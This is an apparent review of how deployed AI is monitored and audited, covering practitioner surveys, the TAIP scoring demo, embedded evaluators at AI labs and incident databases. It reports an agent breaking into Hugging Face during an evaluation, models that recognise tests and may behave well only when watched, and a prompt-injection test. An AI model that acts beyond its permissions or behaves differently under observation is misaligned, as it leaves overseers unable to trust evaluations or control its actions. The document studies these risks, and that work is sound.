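Drift is a change in a system's inputs or behaviour after release. It is hard to detect by comparing the system's answers with the right ones, because in live use the right answers often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never appear.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked 37 people in seven focus groups how they monitor these systems. The participants came from six organisations, including banks and online retailers, and mostly described predictive models rather than chatbots. In six of the seven sessions, teams reported tracking the overall pattern of a model's outputs. One team expects about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive. If the figure jumped to 20%, the team would know, without checking individual predictions,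 that either its customers or the model had changed.

This works well for large changes but would probably have missed the bank's problem. Suppose the chatbot promises a refund, rightly or wrongly, in 5% of conversations about fees, and the update in May adds two wrong promises per 1,000 conversations. In 10,000 such conversations, promises would rise from about 500 to about 520. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 22, so the increase would not look unusual. To find the extra errors, staff would have to check the answers against the bank's terms.

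Some teams get better evidence by recording what the model would have done in a small group of cases, without acting on it, and seeing what happens. Other teams said that regulation or the risk of losses ruled this out. Many relied on people noticing something odd. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. That participant's organisation took months to discover that a faulty filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

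Even experts may disagree about what counts as correct. In two sessions, data scientists were satisfied if a model's predictions matched the real frequency of an event, while business staff wanted the model to trigger the number of actions they expected.

#### Records split between companies

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring of the most capable models draws on data about where businesses have integrated a model and how people use each application, and on reports of impacts and incidents. In the bank's case, the developer, the supplier and the bank would each hold some of these records, and nobody could easily combine them.

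Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, according to work by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, cited by Rao and colleagues. Contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no usage logs, and they cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

Records can be hard to connect even within one company. Leest and colleagues found that in five of the seven sessions, teams had no systematic overview of how their data and models depended on one another. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the source data. They had a record of the change, but no software linked it to the false alarms. A team tracing the same problem across three companies would also need permission from each.

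Groups of agents are also technically harder to monitor. Messages between agents take time to arrive, so no one can record the state of every agent at the same instant, and an investigator may be unable to tell which agent acted first.

#### Updates that arrive faster than reviews

Workshop attendees said it was hard to check new features from vendors before staff or customers started using them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found a similar problem when they interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed AI agents. Teams had adapted their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer, more capable model could still break a working agent. Some teams therefore kept the old model running alongside the new one.

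Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners with 86 systems in use or on trial. In that group, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent human checks are a reasonable safeguard for a small system, but they are hard to sustain as the number of users grows. The study ended in November 2025, so teams may well let agents run longer now.

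Using a second model to judge a chatbot's answers is cheaper than human review, but if the judge runs on the same model as the chatbot, it may make the same mistakes. Workshop attendees asked how to combine model judges with human reviewers but did not agree on an answer.

#### Privacy

Closer monitoring usually means reading more of what people write, which may include their debts, illnesses or family troubles. Removing names does not fully protect their privacy, because the time and details of a conversation can still identify someone.

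One compromise is to study conversations in bulk. Anthropic's Clio tool summarises patterns across many conversations without showing analysts the individual ones. Anthropic describes a trade-off between privacy and detail, and says the tool cannot establish for certain what a user intended. The bank might learn from a summary that more customers were asking about overdraft charges, but not that the chatbot was giving some of them the wrong answer. To discover that, a person or software has to check individual answers.

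#### Weak reasons to look

Monitoring costs money, and a company that finds a fault may have to fix it, report it or compensate people. Workshop attendees said that customers often won't pay extra for monitoring and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Some said it was hard to hire people who could do the work. One complained that an organisation could take months to approve a study of a deployed system, and the system might have changed by then.

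In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, about a third of respondents described what made monitoring difficult, and they mentioned extra work and cost most often. False alarms were part of this, because staff who receive too many stop paying attention. Respondents also said they often monitored generative AI by hand because they could not find suitable tools. About 40% of all respondents said it usually took at least three days to find and fix a problem.

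A system can also seem more reliable than it is when no one monitors it. In the survey, 77% of respondents said they monitored their systems. About three-quarters of this group had run into problems in live use, compared with about half of those who did not monitor. Problems may have prompted some teams to start monitoring, but teams without monitoring probably also missed some of their own failures.

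#### Different behaviour under test

Rao and colleagues cite research in which models recognised that they were being evaluated, and other work warning that a model might behave well only when it expected to be monitored. A good result before release would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, describes methods for detecting deceptive behaviour as underexplored.

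Sampling real conversations is a useful addition to running tests because a system may be able to recognize a test. A list of 500 questions about bank fees looks quite unlike ordinary customer traffic, while an ordinary conversation can contain no sign that someone will review it later. Agents are harder to monitor if they have access to the systems that store their own logs.

There is little evidence from practitioners about deception. At the workshops, people mostly asked how to detect it and did not describe cases they had seen. None of the seven types of problem that respondents reported to Naveed and colleagues involved deception, though respondents would not have reported a deception they had failed to notice.

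### What auditors say they lack

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examines auditors' working conditions through interviews with 35 people who audited AI or built tools for auditors, and catalogues 390 tools. Many of the tools helped with standards or with testing a system, but far fewer helped auditors discover harms (45 tools), communicate findings or press for changes. Auditors often adapted tools meant for something else or built their own, and they had trouble obtaining good data that the audited company had not compromised.

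Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Few auditors at that time seem to have used anything like the frameworks that researchers compare.

*Audit Cards* (2025) describes some of the same problems, based on interviews with people who design, run and report on AI evaluations. Interviewees said that people mostly judged an evaluator's quality informally, from reputation and impressions of past work, and that companies could choose whether to let outsiders examine their models. An auditor who depends on an invitation has a reason not to upset the company. The access rules in the Illinois law should reduce this problem from 2028.

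Standards for auditors are also underdeveloped. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. More than half did not specify a role for the auditor. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete specified training. The review concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits, so a buyer who receives an "audit report" should ask which standard the auditor applied.

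Access was still a problem in November 2026, when *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) described AI companies as reluctant to grant it. The paper argues that more data or computing power may make an important audit possible even when a company resists. The bank's auditors could try a modest version of this by asking the chatbot far more than 500 questions.

### Whether organisations could stop a faulty system

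ISACA polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields. It published the remaining results in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Time needed to halt an AI system after a security incident | Within 60 minutes: 32%; longer: 7%; don't know: 56% |
| Documented process for shutting down or overriding AI | Exists and is regularly tested: 12%; don't know whether one exists: 39% |
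| Confidence that the organisation could investigate and explain a serious incident | High: 43%; low or none: 27% |
| Human oversight of AI's actions | People approve most actions first: 36%; review some afterwards: 26%; step in only when alerted: 11%; don't know: 20% |
| Who is ultimately responsible for harm | Board or executives: 28%; chief information or technology officer: 18%; chief information security officer: 13%; don't know: 20% |

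The 56% figure shows that many of the people who are supposed to check on AI systems, or to help in an emergency, don't know an important part of the plan. It does not show that most organisations would be slow to stop a system, because a privacy officer may not know how to switch off a system that an engineer could stop in a minute. The 12% figure, which ISACA also highlights, is more worrying because an untested shutdown process may fail when staff first need it.

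ISACA sells training and qualifications in AI auditing and security, so it benefits if organisations feel unprepared. Its poll also shows some progress, with 38% reporting a comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, although having a policy is much easier than being able to shut down a chatbot at night.

### How common the problems are and whether the remedies work

Interviews and workshops are useful for learning why something goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because participants are rarely typical. Someone who attends a workshop on monitoring probably cares about it more than most, and a company with something to hide may decline an interview. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

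Surveys have the same weakness. Of the 91 people who responded to Naveed and colleagues, 35% lived in Pakistan and 67% worked in teams of ten or fewer. Their finding that 77% of respondents monitor their systems also seems to conflict with an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use went unmonitored. Both could be right, because someone who monitors two of their ten models could report monitoring in Naveed's survey but add eight unmonitored models to the earlier survey's count. Without a random sample and a shared definition of monitoring, neither figure can be generalized to all AI users.

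The evidence that remedies work is weaker still. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of the 78 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. For generative AI, much of the evidence came from vendors and other non-academic sources. The methods were better at detecting problems than at helping people investigate and fix them, and no source covered an entire system from its incoming data to its effects on users.

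Respondents to the 2025 survey most often chose automatic set-up as a way to improve monitoring, but its popularity doesn't show that it works. A tool that configures monitors badly could add to the false alarms that respondents already complained about. Before relying on a tool, the bank could test it by inserting 50 wrong refund promises into a batch of old conversations, then counting how many the tool caught and how many correct answers it flagged by mistake.

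## Trials of assurance methods and audits on real systems

Few researchers have tried a complete assurance method on a real organisation. The trials so far show that outsiders can get access, ask useful questions and find problems, but none measured whether an AI system harmed fewer people afterwards.

The trials also varied in how realistic they were. One team assessed two real systems, though neither was in regular use at the time. Another demonstrated its method on an invented company. The most realistic trials are audits inside the companies that build the largest models, but most of these have only just begun.

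### An outside assessment of two systems

A team at Carnegie Mellon University presented the fullest trial, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, in June 2026. Under the team's method, an outside assessor works through four steps:

1. Identify the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities.
2. Interview them about every stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring, and collect data, code, models and documents.
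3. Grade each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how the team worked and for what resulted.
4. Write a report with an overall grade and recommendations.

The grading scale has fairly concrete descriptions. For example, a team is "lagging" on one item if it has not considered how people do the task today or how the AI system would fit into their work. The lowest overall grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system. This grade would have helped auditors at the bank whose chatbot wrongly promised refunds. They could not see inside the underlying model, and could have reported that instead of choosing between a pass and a fail.

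The team tried the method on two systems:

| | Document-tagging tool | Housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Private firm with over 1,000 employees | Public agency with over 1,000 employees |
| Purpose | Add standard tags to business documents | Help allocate housing assistance |
| Status at the time | Already shut down | In testing |
| People interviewed | 4 | 7 |
| Roles not represented | End users, affected communities | Affected communities |
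| Problems found | Pressure from leaders despite little evidence that the tool was feasible; too little consultation of users | No way for users to learn the model's effects; knowledge lost as three successive teams worked on it |

The tagging tool's designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for." The people it was meant to help received it badly in testing, and the firm never put it into use. The researchers argue that an assessment at the planning stage would have made this failure cheaper. That is plausible, but the interviewees knew the project had failed and so had a good idea of which decisions to blame, whereas an assessor at the start might have heard mostly enthusiasm.

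In the housing pilot, some interviewees without a technical background struggled with the method's questions, and one doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. The method gives affected communities a role, but the researchers have not yet interviewed anyone from those communities.

#### How much the pilots tested

The researchers used the interviews about the tagging tool to help write the grading scale, then applied the scale to the same tool, so only the housing pilot comes close to an independent test. Members of the research team carried out both pilots. They did not collect the data, performance results or documents that the second step calls for, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of results.

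A bigger limitation for large-scale systems is that neither tool was in live use. The interview questions cover monitoring, but the pilots could not test whether an assessor would notice if a running system got worse after an update.

The team also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Three came from large financial companies, two from the car industry and one from a non-profit. Each watched a ten-minute presentation and then judged how well the method would work. Most thought it was sound and easy to learn, but they had not used it, and the team had found them through its own contacts and referrals.

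The experts' criticisms are more informative than their approval. One said the method was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three wanted changes, such as a new role for "integrators", for companies that build on someone else's model, as the supplier of the bank's chatbot does. Access is another problem, since one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance.

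The researchers did not compare the method with any other. A sceptical consultant with no framework might have found the same problems in the same 11 interviews. The team calls its evidence exploratory and says a proper test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years, with some organisations using the method and others keeping to their usual practice. For chatbots, such a study could be fairly simple. Outsiders could assess a random half of a group of banks, and researchers could then count the wrong answers that chatbots at all the banks gave customers over the following year.

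PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work. This is another reason to want a comparison with a cheaper approach, though it does not cast doubt on the problems the interviewees described.

### TAIP's Copilot demonstration

Lupo and colleagues demonstrated TAIP, the framework that came first in their own benchmark, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. They used an invented Australian firm, "FairOrg", which has 2,000 staff, is testing Copilot and has released an agent called PolicyHelper. Because the firm is invented, the scores illustrate how TAIP works but do not measure how safe Copilot is.

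FairOrg's board starts from one of Australia's voluntary AI guardrails, which covers protecting AI systems and governing data. The board turns this guardrail into a claim that Copilot and PolicyHelper "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle." TAIP then divides the claim into a data branch, weighted 60%, and a user-interaction branch, weighted 40%, each with its own tests.

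| Branch | What the test checks | Weight within branch | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.273 |
| Data | Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.298 |
| Data | Logs record what users and Copilot do | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| Data | Controls keep company data out of unapproved AI tools | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
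| User interaction | The agent resists automated attacks before release | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.350 |
| User interaction | Protection blocks abusive prompts in live use | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| User interaction | Users need a second login factor and an approved device | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |

The data branch scores 0.85 and passes its threshold of 0.80, but the user-interaction branch fails with a score of 0.77. Its main weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that the agent should ignore. The attack software succeeded in three of ten attempts.

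TAIP then combines the branches:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.510 + 0.308 = 0.818

The board's threshold for the whole claim is also 0.80, so the result is "Green with Exceptions". The data branch, which has the larger weight, exceeds its threshold by 0.05 and adds 0.030 to the overall margin. The failed branch falls 0.03 short and subtracts only 0.012.

#### How much failure the total can hide

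The attack test makes up half of a branch that carries 40% of the weight, so it counts for 20% of the total. If FairOrg scored perfectly on the other six tests, every attack on the agent could succeed and the total would still be 0.80, exactly enough to pass.

This matters because the board claimed both data protection and resistance to attack, and the first does not ensure the second. Requiring both branches to pass would have matched the wording better and would have denied FairOrg a green result.

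Lupo and colleagues again reply that the exception keeps the failure visible. In this case, the exception also triggers mandatory work to strengthen PolicyHelper's instructions. This helps the engineers, but not a customer or regulator who is told only that the claim was green.

The colour also depends on the thresholds the board sets. In another example in the same paper, green begins at 0.90 and amber at 0.80, which would have made FairOrg's result amber.

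Ten attacks are too few to support a precise score. One more successful attack would have lowered the total to 0.798, below the board's threshold. If an agent resists seven of ten attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of resistance runs from about 35% to 93%. The total could then be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.86, even if the other scores were exact. Lupo and colleagues mention methods that account for uncertainty as future research.

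Adding up the data test scores can also mislead, because some safeguards depend on others. The rules that stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files work only if the files are labelled. If 78% of sensitive files have labels and the rules block 85% of requests for labelled files, FairOrg would block only about 66% of requests for sensitive files (0.78 × 0.85).

The demonstration shows how a company could combine the results of several commercial security tools in one calculation. But Lupo and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as a test under "real operational conditions", because the company is fictional.

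### Audits inside frontier AI companies

Outside evaluators have often tested a frontier model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses serious risks, because a company may use a model internally long before the public can. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Apollo says that testing the final model could not have caught the problem. Its point about timing is strong, although Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument.

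An embedded evaluator works inside the company with some of an employee's access. This lets outsiders examine training, internal use and the company's own monitoring.

#### A trial with four companies

The non-profit evaluator METR first tried a related approach with several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers.

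The pilot is evidence that competing companies will open unreleased models to the same evaluator in the same month. It also showed that companies can protect secrets without removing most of the important evidence. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

Apollo also cites the report to argue that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator should therefore find out whether the company monitors every place where the model runs and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. These questions matter for ordinary deployers too, since a bank could learn more from asking who reads its chatbot's alerts than from another round of test questions.

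#### How much the evaluators can see

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR members as they would with colleagues.

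A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The terms for two of them show that "embedded" can mean something quite different from "employee-like".

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
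| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions in set categories | Public reports, including on the limits of the work | Company may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

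Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will follow models through training, testing and internal use. The team's questions include whether training rewards subversion and whether anyone could detect subversion from a model's reasoning. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on testing methods to prevent such behaviour. That experience should help it know where to look, but also makes it less independent of OpenAI than an auditor should perhaps be of its client.

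Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the narrower arrangement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least be able to see what it could not examine.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may well satisfy the voluntary White House Accord, but says it falls short of Altman's September pledge. That seems a fair judgement. Transluce and OpenAI plan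 a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Even METR's access to Anthropic has had limits. Before the October announcement, METR had begun a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for this study. It did review internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

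#### What they can publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why the right to publish matters as much as access. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

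This concern is reasonable, particularly if the secrets would help a less careful competitor, but readers then have to trust METR's reasoning without seeing much of the evidence behind it. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Because the range is so wide, outside experts would want to examine the evidence themselves.

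METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a good partial remedy because it lets readers see which conclusions depend on hidden material.

Anthropic had broader rights to redact this study than the terms it announced in October allow. It could redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms, as Сизов reports them, limit redactions to narrow categories decided in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model design. Those terms also let METR state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The difference may be because the study began in August. The next few METR reports will be a better test of the October terms.

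At OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it finds that such a model deceives its developers, the public will not learn of it from the report. This is a serious restriction because internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

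As a safeguard, OpenAI has arranged for an unredacted version to go to the Safety and Security Committee, a group within the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety. The committee could act on a finding that the public never sees, although outsiders could not easily tell whether it had.

#### Who pays and who can end the work

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. METR nearly meets this standard financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Transluce also accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, provides equipment and workspace, and must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Screening for security risks is sensible,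 but an unpaid evaluator isn't fully independent if the company can turn away its staff.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not welcome findings that discourage adoption.

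An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that these ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. He also considers METR too small for the job, and says that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

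According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study of AI research at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. That is enough to investigate one question, but hardly enough to oversee a whole company.

The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR can criticise Anthropic publicly, and the main protection for now is that Anthropic would suffer some embarrassment if it ended the arrangement in response. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but developers will still choose their own auditors.

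#### Levels of audit assurance

Two "independent audits" may not deserve equal confidence, even though they share a label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. Financial auditors already make a similar distinction. In a limited review, an accountant reports only that nothing seemed wrong, while a full audit requires enough checking to support a positive opinion.

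Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with suitable expertise to examine the whole organisation as well as its models, with deep and timely access, and to continue their assurance as risks change. By those standards, Transluce's six weeks with selected tests should rank below an open-ended arrangement with access close to an employee's, however good Transluce's staff are. A clear label would help investors and business customers who don't have time to read each audit's terms.

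Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers could then see what the evaluator was allowed to do, and adding an assurance level would indicate how much confidence the result deserves.

However, levels can't solve the problem of redacted evidence. Even if an auditor saw everything and reached a well-founded conclusion, readers would still have to accept it largely on trust.

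#### What METR's reviews have changed

The clearest results so far come from METR's reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the argument in Anthropic's February report about the catastrophic risk of its models automating research and development. The updated review anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Such a revision would be a modest effect, but an important one if companies are going to justify their decisions through these reports.

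In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rating of Anthropic's written policy could not have revealed this, because the question was whether the company had applied its own threshold correctly. METR could address that question because it had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data.

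Neither review shows that the audits prevented any harm. METR was assessing the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened, so nobody can compare the number of cases before and after the audits. A more realistic test would be whether Anthropic strengthened a safeguard or delayed a model because METR disagreed about the threshold.

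## Incident records as a test of frameworks

Public databases list thousands of ordinary AI failures, although nobody can count the catastrophes that never happened. Researchers can use these records to check whether the monitoring, reporting and shutdown procedures that frameworks call for were in place when a system failed. However, the databases consist mostly of news stories, which rarely mention such procedures.

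### How a public incident database is built

Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other accounts of an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative curates. Human editors then group the submissions that describe the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions, so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people read.

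The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. The monitor lists 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but some are duplicates. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can count as a new incident.

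An incident has to pass six filters to reach either database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, make a record and pass it to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would appear.

Incident records tend to include fatal car crashes and shocking chatbot answers, especially if the victims speak English and have the means to complain. They tend to miss slow, diffuse harms. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single borrower can afford to pursue a complaint, and the lender replaces the model before anyone notices the pattern.

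The bank's wrongly promised refunds would probably also go unrecorded, because most customers would assume they had misread the terms. Air Canada's chatbot made a very similar mistake that did reach the databases. It wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. He took the airline to a tribunal, which ordered it to pay him about C$812. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, found the case in the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, which also covers controversies over algorithms and automation.

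### A study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 2026) searched the AIID for signs that companies had met their duties after release. They began with 1,365 records and kept 1,123 from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment. Removing deliberate misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two rounds of manual review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, leaving 480.

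Software searched the news reports and the database's labels for evidence on nine provisions of the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. The software could rate an incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

| What the researchers looked for | Result |
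|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A serious-incident report (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied it |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system (NIST) | Evidence in 57.5% |
| Compliance with the GDPR | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |
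| A data-protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Evidence in 0.4% |

Mumtaz and colleagues' main claim is that internal monitoring is "a strong indicator of better compliance". Companies' own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and other outsiders found the other 456. Of the incidents detected internally, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. The paper recommends that organisations begin with internal monitoring.

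#### Why the gap is partly built in

The coding rule for Article 72 combined monitoring keywords with the detection method. Finding an incident through its own monitoring helped a company qualify as one that monitors, so internally detected incidents would have scored higher even if both groups of companies had monitored equally well.

The link isn't entirely circular, because the detection method did not settle every case. The percentages correspond to 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents and 24 of the 456 others. But Mumtaz and colleagues do not report the comparison with detection method left out of the coding, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain. Their significance test (p < 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a coding rule that favours one group could produce the same result.

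They also treat a similar pattern under NIST's framework as support, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, against 58.1% of the rest. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two results probably rest on much of the same evidence. The 21 and 24 incidents that passed Article 72 add up to 45, or 9.4% of the total, which is exactly the share with evidence of monitoring under NIST.

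Mumtaz and colleagues also warn against treating the gap as proof that monitoring causes compliance. A company that finds its own faults may be better run in other ways, and the incidents it fixes quietly never enter the database.

#### Duties that did not apply and evidence that nobody published

Most of these incidents happened before the duties existed. The AI Act's monitoring duty formally began in August 2026. NIST's framework dates from 2023, so an incident in 2020 can hardly count as a failure to follow it. The two groups in the comparison together contain all 480 incidents, so the researchers seem to have judged every one by a duty meant for providers of high-risk systems in Europe.

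An incident report may also leave out monitoring that did take place. A journalist who writes about a faulty chatbot has little reason to ask how many conversations the company checks each month. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this and have a separate category for insufficient evidence, but they still describe the 77.1% as non-compliant because the reports show no monitoring.

The result for impact assessments is the least reliable. Companies seldom publish these assessments, so news reports would rarely mention them. The table of coded provisions also omits the relevant GDPR article, so readers can't see what would have counted as evidence. The denominator looks wrong too. The 0.4% figure fits two incidents out of 480, but the GDPR applied to only 219 of them, and one incident out of 219 would be 0.5%. The researchers therefore seem to have counted the other 261 incidents as lacking an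 assessment that the law did not require.

The labels for NIST's categories don't match NIST's text well either:

| Category | Label in the study | Subject in NIST's text |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Ongoing monitoring | Prioritising risks and responding to them |
| MANAGE 2 | Risk response | Strategies to increase benefits and limit harm, including ways to switch a system off |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication and transparency | Risks from third parties |
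| MANAGE 4 | Decommissioning | Plans for monitoring, incident response, recovery and communication |
| GOVERN 4 | Accountability | A culture in which teams consider and communicate risk |

The mismatch matters most for MANAGE 4, the category with the best result. A company that never monitored its system but withdrew it after a scandal would score well there, even though NIST includes monitoring plans in the category. The 57.5% is better interpreted as the share of incidents in which reports mention a withdrawal or suspension, often after outside pressure. Nobody has yet compared the automated coding with expert judgement, so its error rate is unknown.

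#### What survives

Outsiders found 95% of the incidents in the database, so a framework that relies entirely on a company's own monitoring leaves out the people who reveal most public failures. ALTAI's question about whether outsiders can report weaknesses therefore seems more valuable.

The 95% figure does not describe AI failures in general. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, possibly including the companies' own staff, reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors presumably detected the rest. Software inside a company is good at detecting slowdowns and outages, but these seldom make the news.

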